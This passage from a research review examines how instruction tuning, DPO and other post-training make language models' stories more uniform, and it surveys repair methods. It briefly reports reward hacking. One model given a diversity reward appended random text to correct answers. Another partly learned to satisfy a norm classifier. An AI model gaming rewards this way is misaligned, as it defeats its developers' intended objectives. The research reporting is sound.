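| Workshop | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
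| StoryStar | 0.107 | 0.110 | 0.093 | 0.083 |

This is the strongest evidence in the study that post-training itself weakens an ability the base model had. The control does not rule out every effect of the prompt, because the tuned checkpoints still used the chat template and the base model did not. Separating the template's effect from that of the weights would require also testing the tuned model without the template.

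### Three kinds of fiction become one

The human authors' writing differed quite a bit across the three collections, but the tuned model's writing mostly did not reflect those differences. The next table shows emotional charge, the share of sentences expressing either conflict or surprise and curiosity.

| Stories | Human | Base | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
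| *The New Yorker* | 41.0% | 79.2% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Workshop | 26.5% | 44.9% | 24.3% | 20.3% | 19.5% |
| StoryStar | 23.2% | 33.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% | 17.3% |

The human authors' highest and lowest collections were about 18 percentage points apart, compared with about 3 points in the final model's continuations. The gap in thematic unevenness shrank by 62 per cent. The largest stylistic distance between any two human collections was 0.61, compared with 0.01 between the final model's versions of them. The tuned model had instructions to keep each story's own style and voice, and at least 40 per cent of the story to copy from.

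Emotional charge fell most for *The New Yorker*, by about 20 points from the human level, compared with 7 for the workshop stories and 6 for StoryStar. *The New Yorker* had the largest drop because it started furthest from the style the model settled on. A researcher who compared the final model only with StoryStar might conclude that it wrote much as people do, but the result depends heavily on which people's stories are used for comparison.

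Most of the merging happened during DPO. After instruction tuning, the collections were still about 12 points apart in emotional charge, and their spread in thematic unevenness was 0.015, slightly more than among the human authors. DPO reduced these gaps to less than 4 points and 0.004. So the instruction-tuned model's writing still varied with the kind of story it was continuing, and DPO removed most of that variation.

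### Is this only good editing?

Li and colleagues give two reasons to reject the idea that tuning is simply a form of editing. A magazine editor also cuts excess emotion, smooths erratic passages and makes the style consistent, and such changes might improve the base model's fiction if it is overwrought and uneven.

They argue first that tuning overshoots, leaving the model further from human emotion than the base model was. Their figures support this only for neutral narration, where the base model was 15.5 points below the *New Yorker* authors and the final model 16.4 above. The final model ended closer to the human authors on conflict, where the base model was about 27 points too high and the final model 12 too low. It also ended closer on surprise and curiosity, where the base model was off by 11.5 points and the final model by 8.

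Their second reason is better. *New Yorker* stories have been professionally edited, and tuning moved the model's style further from them, from a distance of 0.25 to 0.52. If tuning worked like that magazine's editors, the distance should have fallen. The distance to the workshop stories did fall, from 0.088 to 0.018, so one could argue that the model learned to edit for a writing workshop. But the merging of the three collections is hard to explain as editing of any kind, because a good editor does not make every contributor sound alike.

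The study's own repeated samples also became less varied after training. Among the five continuations of a single opening, variance in style fell to 83 per cent of the base model's level after instruction tuning, then to 37 per cent after DPO. It was 43 per cent after RLVR. The base figure is less reliable because the base model's continuations were short, but the checkpoints just before and after DPO wrote at similar length, and variance fell by more than half from one to the other.

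The editing account does describe instruction tuning fairly well. In all three collections, the checkpoint after that stage was the closest of the four to the human authors in emotional charge. After DPO, the model fell clearly below the human authors in every collection. The instruction-tuned checkpoint's rhythm was already too even, but it would still be a better choice than this family's base or final model for continuations with a human level of conflict and surprise.

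### Other model families

Li and colleagues repeated the test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. For each model, the developer had published the base and finished versions but none from the stages in between. Emotional charge and thematic unevenness both fell from the base version to the finished one in all nine combinations of model and story collection.

The size of the changes varied a great deal, and the muted emotion of Olmo did not recur. On *The New Yorker*, the finished models landed close to the human authors:

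| Model | Human | Base | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 41.0% | 67.6% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2% | 68.4% | 35.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.1% | 55.1% | 32.8% |

(The human figures differ because Li and colleagues recalculated them for the stories each model had continued.) On the workshop and StoryStar collections, all three finished models still had more emotional charge than the human authors. Llama barely changed on these collections and remained at more than twice the human level. So tuning reduced emotional charge in every family, but it clearly went too far only in Olmo. For the others, the editing account fits this measure quite well.

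The results are more consistent for thematic unevenness, which was below the human level for every finished model in every collection. But Gemma's base model was already below that level. On *The New Yorker*, Gemma scored 0.096 before post-training and 0.095 after, compared with 0.107 for the human authors, so post-training can have caused very little of its evenness. Llama's score fell the most, from 0.084 to 0.068.

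The results for style were mixed. Gemma's style variance on *The New Yorker* fell from 0.47 of the human level to 0.09, well below Olmo's final 0.52. Llama's barely changed on *The New Yorker*, from 0.39 to 0.41, but rose from 0.75 to 1.35 on the workshop stories. All three base models varied less in style than the *New Yorker* authors did, so the Olmo base model's sixfold variance seems specific to that model, its prompt and the high temperature, rather than a general feature of untuned writing.

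Li and colleagues tested only short, contemporary stories in English. Each model had to continue a long opening, which may have kept the tuned models' writing closer to human writing than an open-ended request would have.

### Which stage costs the most variety?

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had already asked this question about stories and blamed DPO. They chose 53 prompts, each with at least 50 human stories, from a Reddit forum where one person posts a premise and others reply with stories. The collection they used was made before chatbots were common. Every model wrote 50 stories per prompt, each up to 500 tokens long, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95.

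Base models often answered a bare prompt with repetitive text or something other than a story. To prevent this, Peeperkorn and colleagues began each story with the first 20 tokens of a human one. The 50 openings differ, which adds a little variety, but the same amount for every model. They also tested the tuned models both with the chat template and with the plain text prompt used for the base models.

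They measured the variety of stories for each prompt in several ways, including the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a set effectively contains. Fifty identical stories score 1, and fifty with nothing in common score 50. They calculated it both from the words in the stories and from numerical representations of their meaning. They also compared the model's stories with the human ones across all prompts, using precision (the share of the model's stories that fall within the range of the human stories) and recall (the share of the human stories that fall within the range of the model's).

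In all five model families tested (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and two generations of OLMo), the tuned model's stories were significantly less varied than the base model's. Precision rose, meaning that the tuned models' stories were more likely to resemble human ones, but recall fell, meaning that they covered less of the range of human stories. Variety fell even when the base and tuned models received the same plain prompt, so the chat template cannot explain all of the loss. Using the template usually reduced variety further, as Yun and colleagues also found.

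Peeperkorn and colleagues could test the intermediate checkpoints of the two OLMo models, which have 7 billion parameters each. Instruction tuning reduced variety, DPO reduced it much more, and RLVR (which only the newer model had) made little difference. The differences between stages were clearest in recall and in MAUVE, a score for how closely the whole collection of model stories matches the human collection. To increase variety, the researchers averaged the tuned model's next-token scores with the base model's, using only tokens that were already likely under the tuned model. This modestly increased variety for every model except Llama, without lowering precision.

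Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, argue instead that where diversity is lost depends on the training data and cannot be attributed to one method. They studied 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from three lines of training that started with the same base model. The Think and Instruct lines both went through instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. The answers used to tune Think came from two reasoning models, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. The third line, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

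The researchers tested the checkpoints on 15 tasks. Only one is creative, and it uses 500 writing prompts from the same Reddit forum. The others cover summarising, programming, mathematics, factual questions, general instructions and contested opinions. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and measured the average difference in meaning between them. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored.

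| Line and tasks | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Think, stories only | −56% | −6% | −1% | 37% |
| Instruct, stories only | −49% | −9% | −4% | 37% |

Averaged over all tasks, the two lines lost variety at different training stages. On a test of predicting what a program prints, for example, the Instruct line lost 9 per cent during instruction tuning and 63 per cent during DPO. On stories, the two lines hardly differed. Instruction tuning caused most of the loss in both, and both ended with 37 per cent. The data may generally determine which stage reduces variety most, but the one creative task gives little support for this.

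Another problem with comparing the two lines is that the Instruct model's instruction tuning started from the instruction-tuned Think model, not the base model, so the 49 per cent loss combines the effects of both rounds. The base model's raw story diversity score was 0.540. The first round reduced it to 0.240, and the second raised it slightly to 0.276. Karouzos and colleagues attribute such recoveries to the broader data, but acknowledge that retraining a narrowed model might be enough to produce them.

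The tuned stories used more varied phrasing than the base model's but were more alike in meaning, so a comparison of wording alone would have missed the loss of variety. The Think line's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct stories a set effectively contains, was 6.9 for 16 base-model stories and 2.6 for 16 stories from either finished model.

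Making the Think model answer without first reasoning raised its story diversity only from 0.199 to 0.245, still less than half of the base model's. Reasoning first therefore explains some of the lost diversity, but most of it came from changes that training made to the model's weights.

### Why the answers differ

For stories, Peeperkorn and colleagues attributed most of the loss to DPO, while Karouzos and colleagues attributed it to instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues, who measured the number of plausible next tokens, had found a larger effect from instruction tuning in two of three cases. The studies used different generations of models and different data, so each result could be correct for the models tested.

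The way each study began its stories may also matter. Peeperkorn and colleagues supplied a human opening so that the base models would write stories. Karouzos and colleagues mention no such opening, and a model judge preferred the instruction-tuned models' stories to the base model's at least 93 per cent of the time. Some of the base model's answers were probably repetitive, or not stories at all, and these count as variety under a measure of distance. If so, instruction tuning would appear to reduce diversity a lot partly because it kept the model on task. Karouzos and colleagues separated useful variety from errors on tasks with checkable answers, but could not do so for stories. Researchers who count only answers of acceptable quality have found that tuning can increase variety.

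Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They gave every checkpoint a long opening, and among continuations of the same opening, instruction tuning reduced variance in style by 17 per cent and DPO reduced what remained by more than half. With an open prompt, a model has to choose a subject, a setting and characters, and instruction tuning may narrow those choices most. When the opening already supplies them, the model is left to vary how it tells the story, which DPO seems to narrow more. This would also fit Springer and colleagues' finding that much of the variety lost in instruction tuning is in subject matter. It remains a conjecture, because none of these studies tested the same checkpoints with both open prompts and supplied openings.

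The two stages also do not always contribute in the same proportions. In the workshop stories that Li and colleagues tested, thematic unevenness fell during instruction tuning, and DPO did not reduce it further. The stage-by-stage results in all three studies also come from models trained by the Allen Institute for AI. A developer that used narrower instruction data or a gentler form of preference optimisation might find a different division between the two stages.

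The studies agree much more about the last stage, RLVR, which had little effect on the variety of stories in any of them. This was not just because the earlier stages had already removed the variety. The RL-Zero models skipped those stages, going straight from base training to reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, precise instructions or general requests, and they kept between 97 and 101 per cent of the base model's story diversity. Their stories were not noticeably better than the base model's, and the model judge preferred them only about half the time.

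## Experiments on the training data: does tuning create sameness or reveal it?

Comparing checkpoints shows when a model's stories become alike, but not where the sameness comes from. Instruction tuning may teach the model a narrow set of answers, or the base model may already favour those answers in certain contexts and tuning may keep it in such a context all the time. The difference matters because a developer can replace narrow tuning data fairly easily, but can do much less about a preference that comes from base training. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have changed the tuning data and measured the effect on the writing.

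Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the preference is already in the base model. They took 100 open-ended requests that models tend to answer in similar ways, and sampled 50 answers to each from successive checkpoints of four open models. The table shows the average similarity in meaning between answers to the same request, with a score of 1 for identical answers.

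| Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, before any training on preferences. The requests with the most uniform answers at that point were nearly the same ones that had the most uniform answers later. DPO still removed about a third of the remaining distance between answers in the two Tülu models. This fits Karouzos and colleagues' finding that variety falls at different stages in different lines of training. The comparison leaves out the base models, so it cannot separate the sameness that instruction tuning created from the sameness that was already there.

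### Teaching a model only the format

To separate them, Fortier and colleagues instruction-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model themselves. They used 950 examples from LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen requests and answers that contains no requests for metaphors, and added 30 metaphors, all in the form "[topic] is a [image]". They then asked the tuned model for 100 metaphors on each of five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The 30 examples did not cover these topics and avoided the images that models usually choose for them, such as a river for time.

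The model therefore had no metaphor about time to copy, but it still compared time to a river most often. Its most common images for other topics were a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its metaphors for hope were more varied. When the researchers changed the sentence pattern to "Like [image], [topic] is", much the same images appeared, though less often.

The model probably learned more than a sentence pattern from these 30 examples. Claude wrote them over several rounds of prompting for creative and unusual metaphors, so they also share a literary style, and the other 950 examples train the model to answer as an assistant. The model may favour rivers and photographs only when it writes in that style. The association between time and rivers would still come from base training, but the tuning data would have helped select it.

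### Adding a single example

Next, the researchers added one metaphor per topic to the tuning data and trained a new model each time. In different runs, the added metaphor used the favourite image, the second most common, the sixth most common, or a food the model had never chosen. One of the food metaphors begins "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". Training went through the data 14 times, and the test used exactly the same request.

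When the added example used the favourite image, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of the new metaphors, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1 to 12 per cent. The food images did not carry over to the new metaphors at all.

These runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This might make it harder for the model to memorise a sentence, so Fortier and colleagues repeated the experiment, training all the weights. The next table shows how often each topic's favourite image appeared in the repeat.

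| Topic and favourite image | Format examples only | Favourite image added | Food image added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

Again, none of the new metaphors used the food images. But the food examples did have an effect. As the last column shows, every favourite became less common, and the photograph's share fell by more than half. In the LoRA runs the average drop was smaller, from 39 to 32 per cent. Fortier and colleagues infer that more varied tuning data might not be a direct solution to convergence. These figures are more encouraging, since a single odd example seems to have made the model use its favourites less, even though the model never repeated the example.

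The claim that tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one also depends on how often an example appears in the data. When the researchers included five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor, still less than 1 per cent of the examples, the model did learn it. Fortier and colleagues consider even one copy a strong test, because models converge on many requests that never appear in their tuning data. That argument is fair for metaphors about time but weaker for stories, since a commercial or open tuning set can contain thousands of stories by one model, all with that model's habits.

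### Base models given three kinds of prompt

If the preferences come from base training, base models should show them too. Fortier and colleagues tested three base models with three prompts. The basic prompt introduced a metaphor about the topic and left the sentence unfinished. The second prompt listed three familiar metaphors first, including life as a journey and love as a battlefield. The third, the assistant prompt, added "Sure! Happy to help." before the basic prompt.

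With the basic prompt, the metaphors for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. (Many of these answers broke the sentence pattern, so the program that extracted the images could not always find the right word, and some of the measured variety may be error.) With the assistant prompt, all three models gave their most uniform answers:

| Base model | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
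| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
| Olmo 3 7B | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

Four words of assistant-like text were enough to make a base model write about time much as a tuned one does, but the result is weaker for the other topics. In Llama, the river and the shadow were favourites both before tuning and after the format experiment, but a photograph, a map and a compass replaced the time machine, the bridge and the light. The base model seems to have several possible favourites for a topic, and tuning affects which one it uses most.

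In a further test, the examples in the prompt changed how often Llama used its favourite metaphors for time. When the prompt listed three very common metaphors, 82 per cent of Llama's answers used a river and 17 per cent a thief. When it listed three that made sense but were less familiar, the river fell to 27 per cent and the thief to 2 per cent, and the rest of the answers were spread over 26 other images. A text predictor should do this, since a list of clichés probably continues with another cliché. On this reading, the base model has learned that text in an assistant's voice tends to be conventional.

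The base model may have learned to converge from text written by earlier assistants. The web now contains a lot of chatbot writing, and some developers deliberately add instruction data to base training. Fortier and colleagues suggest that this may be why Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the others. They did not examine the base training documents, so they have not shown that a model trained only on human writing would converge the same way. They also tuned only one model, on a small dataset, and studied one-sentence metaphors, which involve far fewer choices than a story.

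### Finding the tuned model's pattern in the base model

Samanta and colleagues' study of random digits and die rolls supports the same view with a more exact comparison. It covers 15 tasks, each with a fixed list of valid answers, such as choosing a prime number under 50. For each task, the researchers began the model's answer with each of 100 phrases, some formal and some playful, and collected 2,000 valid answers per phrase. This gave them 100 patterns of preference for every checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.

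They then looked for the base model's "seed", the one pattern out of its 100 that was closest on average to the instruction-tuned model's patterns. To test whether tuning had really gathered the patterns around it, they computed

> distance ratio = greatest distance from the seed to a tuned pattern / greatest distance from the seed to a base pattern

A low ratio means the tuned model's patterns all lie near the seed while the base model's are spread out. The ratio fell sharply after instruction tuning. DPO and later training moved more answers onto the options the seed favoured. By the end of training, the share of answers on those options was about 43 per cent above the base model's average for OLMo 2 and 28 per cent above it for Tülu 3. The main exception was choosing an integer between 1 and 500, where the answers did not concentrate this way.

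A seed from OLMo 2's base model also matched the tuned answers of Tülu 3, which is built on a different base model. The pattern therefore probably reflects something the two models' training documents have in common.

"Predict" is a strong word for these results because the researchers chose each seed by comparing 100 candidates with the tuned model's answers, and a fairly close match is likely among so many. They did the same when they matched OLMo 2's patterns to Tülu 3. The seed did predict the effect of the later stages, which played no part in choosing it. The researchers leave identifying the seed before instruction tuning to future work. Even on the open tasks where they found no seed, later training concentrated the model's output on answers already common after instruction tuning.

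### The lighthouse keeper called Elias

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) instead started with the habits of finished models and searched for their source. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think to write a story, using five slightly different prompts. Each model wrote 1,000 stories per prompt, for a total of 20,000 stories and 12.8 million words.

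At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2 per cent and "keeper" in 48.1 per cent. The others were the names Elias (26.5 per cent), Mara (16.7) and Elara (13.1), and six occupations, including clockmaker, baker and librarian. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". With 50 more words, the list covered 98 per cent of the stories.

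These prompts gave the models no details to build on, and many real users write much longer ones. Hamilton and Mimno mention similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but their figures cover only the bare request. They also used the vendors' smaller models to save money.

They then compared the rates of these words in three other kinds of text: 2,700 novels published from 2007 to 2021, web fiction that a classifier picked out of Olmo 3's base training data, and the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data. The table gives occurrences per million words for some of the 11.

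| Word | The models' stories | Published novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

The words are far less common in every source than in the models' own stories. "Elara" is about 90 times as common in the post-training stories as in web fiction, so the name very likely entered through post-training. But "Keeper" is less common in the post-training stories than in web fiction, so its frequency in the models' stories needs another explanation.

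Only 3,053 of the post-training stories, or 3.8 per cent, contain any of the 11 words. The rate rises from stage to stage:

| Stage | Stories | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The increase suggests, but doesn't prove, that later stages push the model towards these stories. For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair. If lighthouses were equally common in the rejected stories, DPO would not directly train the model to favour them.

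If there was such a preference, it could have been mild. Suppose the instruction-tuned model wrote these stories 3 per cent of the time, as in its data, and preference training raised that to 88.3 per cent, multiplying the odds by about 244. Under the formula for preference optimisation, with a β of 0.1, that increase requires a reward advantage of 0.55, which means raters would choose the lighthouse story 63 per cent of the time. Actual training does not reach the formula's exact solution, and the starting rate for such a bare request is unknown, so the calculation shows only that a few thousand stories and a modest preference could in principle be enough.

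Hamilton and Mimno offer a different explanation, which they present as a question for future work. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some contain crude humour or adult content. The finished model rarely writes anything like that. Post-training may teach it to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual material, leaving the "safest" samples, such as a kindly keeper tending a lamp. No experiment has tested this conjecture. It would explain why the model avoids most of the stories it was trained on, but not why it writes about a lighthouse rather than a bakery or a school, which are just as safe.

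### Whether the two findings conflict

Fortier and colleagues locate convergence in the base model, while Hamilton and Mimno find that the words on which models converge are rare in base training data. Both results can hold because a word that is rare overall can still be likely in a particular context. "Lighthouse" makes up about five in every million words of web fiction, but it could still be a likely choice in a gentle, generic story that begins in an assistant's voice. Metaphors for time also depended on context. They varied widely after a plain introduction, but after a cheerful greeting the metaphor was a river 87 per cent of the time. A preliminary analysis by Fortier and colleagues found that the frequency of words in the training documents did not by itself predict where models converge.

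Most stories in the post-training data answer requests from real users, who often name the characters and the plot. When a request has no details, the model has only the generic stories to imitate, and Hamilton and Mimno found that lighthouse stories were concentrated among these. The relevant figure is therefore the share of lighthouse stories among answers to requests without details, which could be well above 3.8 per cent.

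The two studies may also describe different kinds of sameness. Rivers and thieves are old human metaphors for time, so any model trained on human writing could have learned them. The name Elara almost never appears in novels, so it is closer to the sandwich, an unlikely choice that repetition in the tuning data turned into a habit.

Springer and colleagues tested the effect of repetition across a whole dataset instead of in one sentence. From a large collection of synthetic stories labelled by topic and persona, they drew several sets of about 200,000 stories. One set covered 5 topics, another 14 and another 48, with equal numbers of stories on each topic. After ordinary instruction tuning, models tuned on sets with more topics wrote about a wider range of topics. Tuning data can therefore make a model's stories narrower, which the single-example experiment could not test. They also found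 that larger models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones before tuning but less varied ones after it, which they attribute to larger models fitting the tuning data more closely.

Two more experiments would show how far each account explains the lighthouses. Researchers could give the Olmo 3 base model an assistant-like opening, ask it for stories and count the lighthouses. They could also repeat the post-training without the 3,053 stories. If lighthouses appeared in both cases, base training would be the main cause; if they appeared in neither, the post-training data would be. The same experiments might well give different results for names and settings.

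### Repairs as evidence about the cause

Attempts to restore variety also help answer the question, because each changes one part of the process. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, found that a little extra training brings back much of the base model's variety, which should not happen if tuning had erased it. They took 4,000 writing prompts from Tülu 3's instruction data and had a base model and its tuned version write the answers together. The base model supplied words wherever the next word was uncertain, and the tuned model supplied punctuation and the more predictable words. The researchers enclosed the base model's passages in special markers, then trained the tuned model on 12,000 of these answers. It learned to insert the markers itself and to write more freely between them.

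The table compares two of the five models tested before and after this training. For the plot score, a model judge reduces each story to a diagram of characters and events, then estimates how much the diagrams differ.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B: before | Llama 3.1 8B: after | Qwen3 8B: before | Qwen3 8B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of distinct stories | 2.91 | 4.75 | 3.26 | 3.93 |
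| Difference in meaning | 0.309 | 0.458 | 0.399 | 0.369 |
| Difference in plot | 0.366 | 0.545 | 0.453 | 0.498 |
| Relevance to the prompt (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.39 | 3.36 | 3.02 |
| Writing quality (1–10) | 5.93 | 6.65 | 6.56 | 6.90 |

Among Llama's stories for the same prompt, the share of names that were not repeats rose from 18 to 37 per cent. Three students compared sets of five stories from the two Llama versions and judged the new version's set more creative 70.3 per cent of the time. They judged it more varied only 57.4 per cent of the time, which could be chance, and they agreed so little about quality that Sahu and colleagues left those ratings out. Relevance to the prompt fell in all five models, so some of the new variety came from ignoring parts of the request.

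This roughly reverses the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which a tuned model supplied words where a base model was uncertain, and the base model's writing became narrower. Together, the two experiments suggest that much of the difference between tuned and base models lies in a limited number of choices, and that the tuned model can still learn to make them as its base model would. That supports the view that tuning hides variety more than it destroys it. It fits less well with the idea that the base model was already uniform, because the base model's choices made the stories differ even when it made them within an assistant's answer.

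The annotation method of Springer and colleagues gives more direct evidence against that idea. Their models wrote labels for the subject before writing the story, and instruction tuning did not train how they chose those labels. At 2.5 billion parameters, the average variety of the stories, measured over eight features such as location and genre, was 8.56 for the base model, 6.88 after ordinary instruction tuning and 8.30 with the annotation method. If base training had already led the model to one dominant subject for each request, leaving the choice of labels untrained would have preserved that subject too. When the same model wrote without labels, its score fell to 7.01, so the part of the model exposed to tuning had narrowed almost as much as it does under ordinary instruction tuning.

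The repair did little for a model whose base training had not included labels, leaving its diversity close to that of ordinary tuning. Models of this size can also write stories that are varied but not good. One example in the paper opens with a soaring crime rate and a decline in "the medical field".

### Changing what preference training rewards

Other repairs leave instruction tuning alone and change the preference stage. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, used stories from the Reddit writing-prompts forum, with readers' votes as a measure of quality. For each pair of a better and a worse story, they multiplied DPO's usual training loss by a weight:

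> new loss = δ × ordinary DPO loss

The weight δ is the average distance between the better story and all the others for the same prompt. A good story that is twice as far from the rest therefore counts twice as much. (The method needs at least three stories per prompt, because with only two, both are equally far from the rest.)

The weighting made a model's stories more varied than ordinary DPO did, with little loss of quality. The best version, built on Llama 3.1 8B, matched the variety of the human stories and came close to GPT-4o in estimated quality. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports a 23 per cent gain in diversity and a 5 per cent drop in quality. Given the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now", GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while the modified Llama's stories included one about bear princes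 and another set underwater. Since changing only the weighting increased variety, some of the narrowing must come from how preference training uses its data.

Related methods change which pairs the model is trained on, or what counts as the better answer. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) pairs unusual good answers with common poor ones. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds novelty and surprise to Chung and colleagues' weighting. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (2026), Samuel, Chang and Iyyer start with answers from the base model, have the tuned model rewrite them, filter the results for safety and quality, and build preference pairs from what remains.

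The most elaborate repair is DivLM, which Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) describe in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*. They first trained a base model further on 18 million tokens of fiction. To make it follow instructions again, they used simple arithmetic on the weights:

> new model = fiction-trained base + *s* × (tuned model − original base)

The expression in brackets is everything the vendor's post-training changed, and *s*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to restore. The researchers had to choose *s* carefully to recover instruction-following without losing the variety they had gained. Restoring more of the vendor's changes reduces variety further, which is fairly direct evidence that the changes themselves reduce it.

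They then used reinforcement learning on groups of stories written for the same prompt. A model judge identified each story's genre, style, tone and names, and a story received a higher reward if the group was evenly spread over the categories. The reward for names fell to zero if every name in a story appeared in all the others. On average, DivLM scored more than 9 per cent higher on diversity than alternative methods while preserving overall quality.

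However, a model can exploit a reward for variety. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model trained on mathematics with one reward for a correct result and another for diversity. The model learned to give the right answer and then add random text. Requiring the text to resemble the prompt did not help, because the model then added random text on a related subject. The problem disappeared when a reward model scored the whole response. DivLM guards against this problem by rewarding variety only in stories that reach a minimum quality.

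Even a training method that succeeds in restoring variety may restore only the kinds it measures. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, found that models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity still converged in their emotional arcs (how feeling rises and falls over a story) and types of opening. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training amplifies preferences that are only implicit in the reward.

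That would be a serious limit on weighting methods in particular. If readers tend to vote for stories that open in the middle of the action, most of the preferred stories will open that way, including the unusual ones about bears and underwater kingdoms. Giving the unusual stories more weight would widen the range of subjects but still teach the model the same opening. Typicality bias is another hidden preference of this kind. DivLM's rewards would detect a repeated name or genre, but stories spread evenly over genres and tones could still all move from loss to reconciliation.

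## What safety and values training does to fiction

Safety and values training targets content, unlike most of the training described so far, which makes stories more alike without targeting what happens in them. It teaches a model to avoid or oppose violence, deceit, cruelty and explicit sex, which a lot of fiction depends on. Researchers have shown they can deliberately make the characters in a model's stories behave better. It is much less certain that the safety training of ordinary assistants does this unintentionally.

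### Training a story model on social norms

The most direct attempt is an early one, *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020). Peng, Li and colleagues trained separate copies of the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI base model, on ROCStories (a set of five-sentence stories about everyday life), science-fiction plot summaries from fan sites, and *Plotto*, a book that catalogues plots for writers. Each copy then continued sentences from its own collection, and a classifier labelled every continuation as normative (describing socially acceptable behaviour) or non-normative.

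The classifier came from earlier work that used *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always does the right thing. It worked badly on ROCStories, so for those Peng and colleagues trained a new classifier on labels they had collected themselves. During training they added a penalty to the ordinary loss for each sentence:

> penalty = ρ × β × (1 − C) × average word loss

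*C* is 1 if the classifier calls the sentence normative and 0 otherwise, so an acceptable sentence has no penalty. The average word loss is the usual next-token loss, which also stays in the total to keep the text coherent. The number ρ sets the strength of the penalty. β starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.05 with each round of training.

The researchers checked the classifier against the judgments of 70 crowd workers, with at least three workers judging each continuation. The table shows the share of non-normative continuations before and after training with the penalty.

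| Fiction | Classifier: before | Classifier: after | Crowd workers: before | Crowd workers: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStories | 64% | 26% | 58% | 23% |
| *Plotto* | 81% | 59% | 73% | 53% |
| Science fiction | 35% | 16% | 27% | 18% |

The crowd workers confirmed all three falls, although the first two rows come from only about 50 sentences each. For science fiction, they found a fall of 8 percentage points, while the classifier measured 19. The model had probably learned in part to produce text that scored well on the classifier, a common result of training against an automatic score. The text stayed about as predictable as before, so it was presumably still fluent, but nobody judged the quality of the stories.

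The classifier assessed one sentence at a time, which is a serious limitation with fiction. It labelled as non-normative a sentence about a man who "considers himself morally superior to his family because he is wealthy", which could easily open a novel in which he learns better. Penalising single sentences discourages a model from depicting bad behaviour, even when the story later condemns, punishes or mocks it.

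Good behaviour is also distinct from positive sentiment. When Peng and colleagues labelled 600 sentences for both norms and sentiment, the labels agreed only 53 per cent of the time. A funeral, for example, is sad but proper, and a story can describe a swindle cheerfully. Training for good behaviour may therefore help explain why, in *Narrative Flattening*, post-training reduced anger and disapproval in stories but left sadness slightly above the human level. This explanation is untested, because the study did not separate safety data from the rest.

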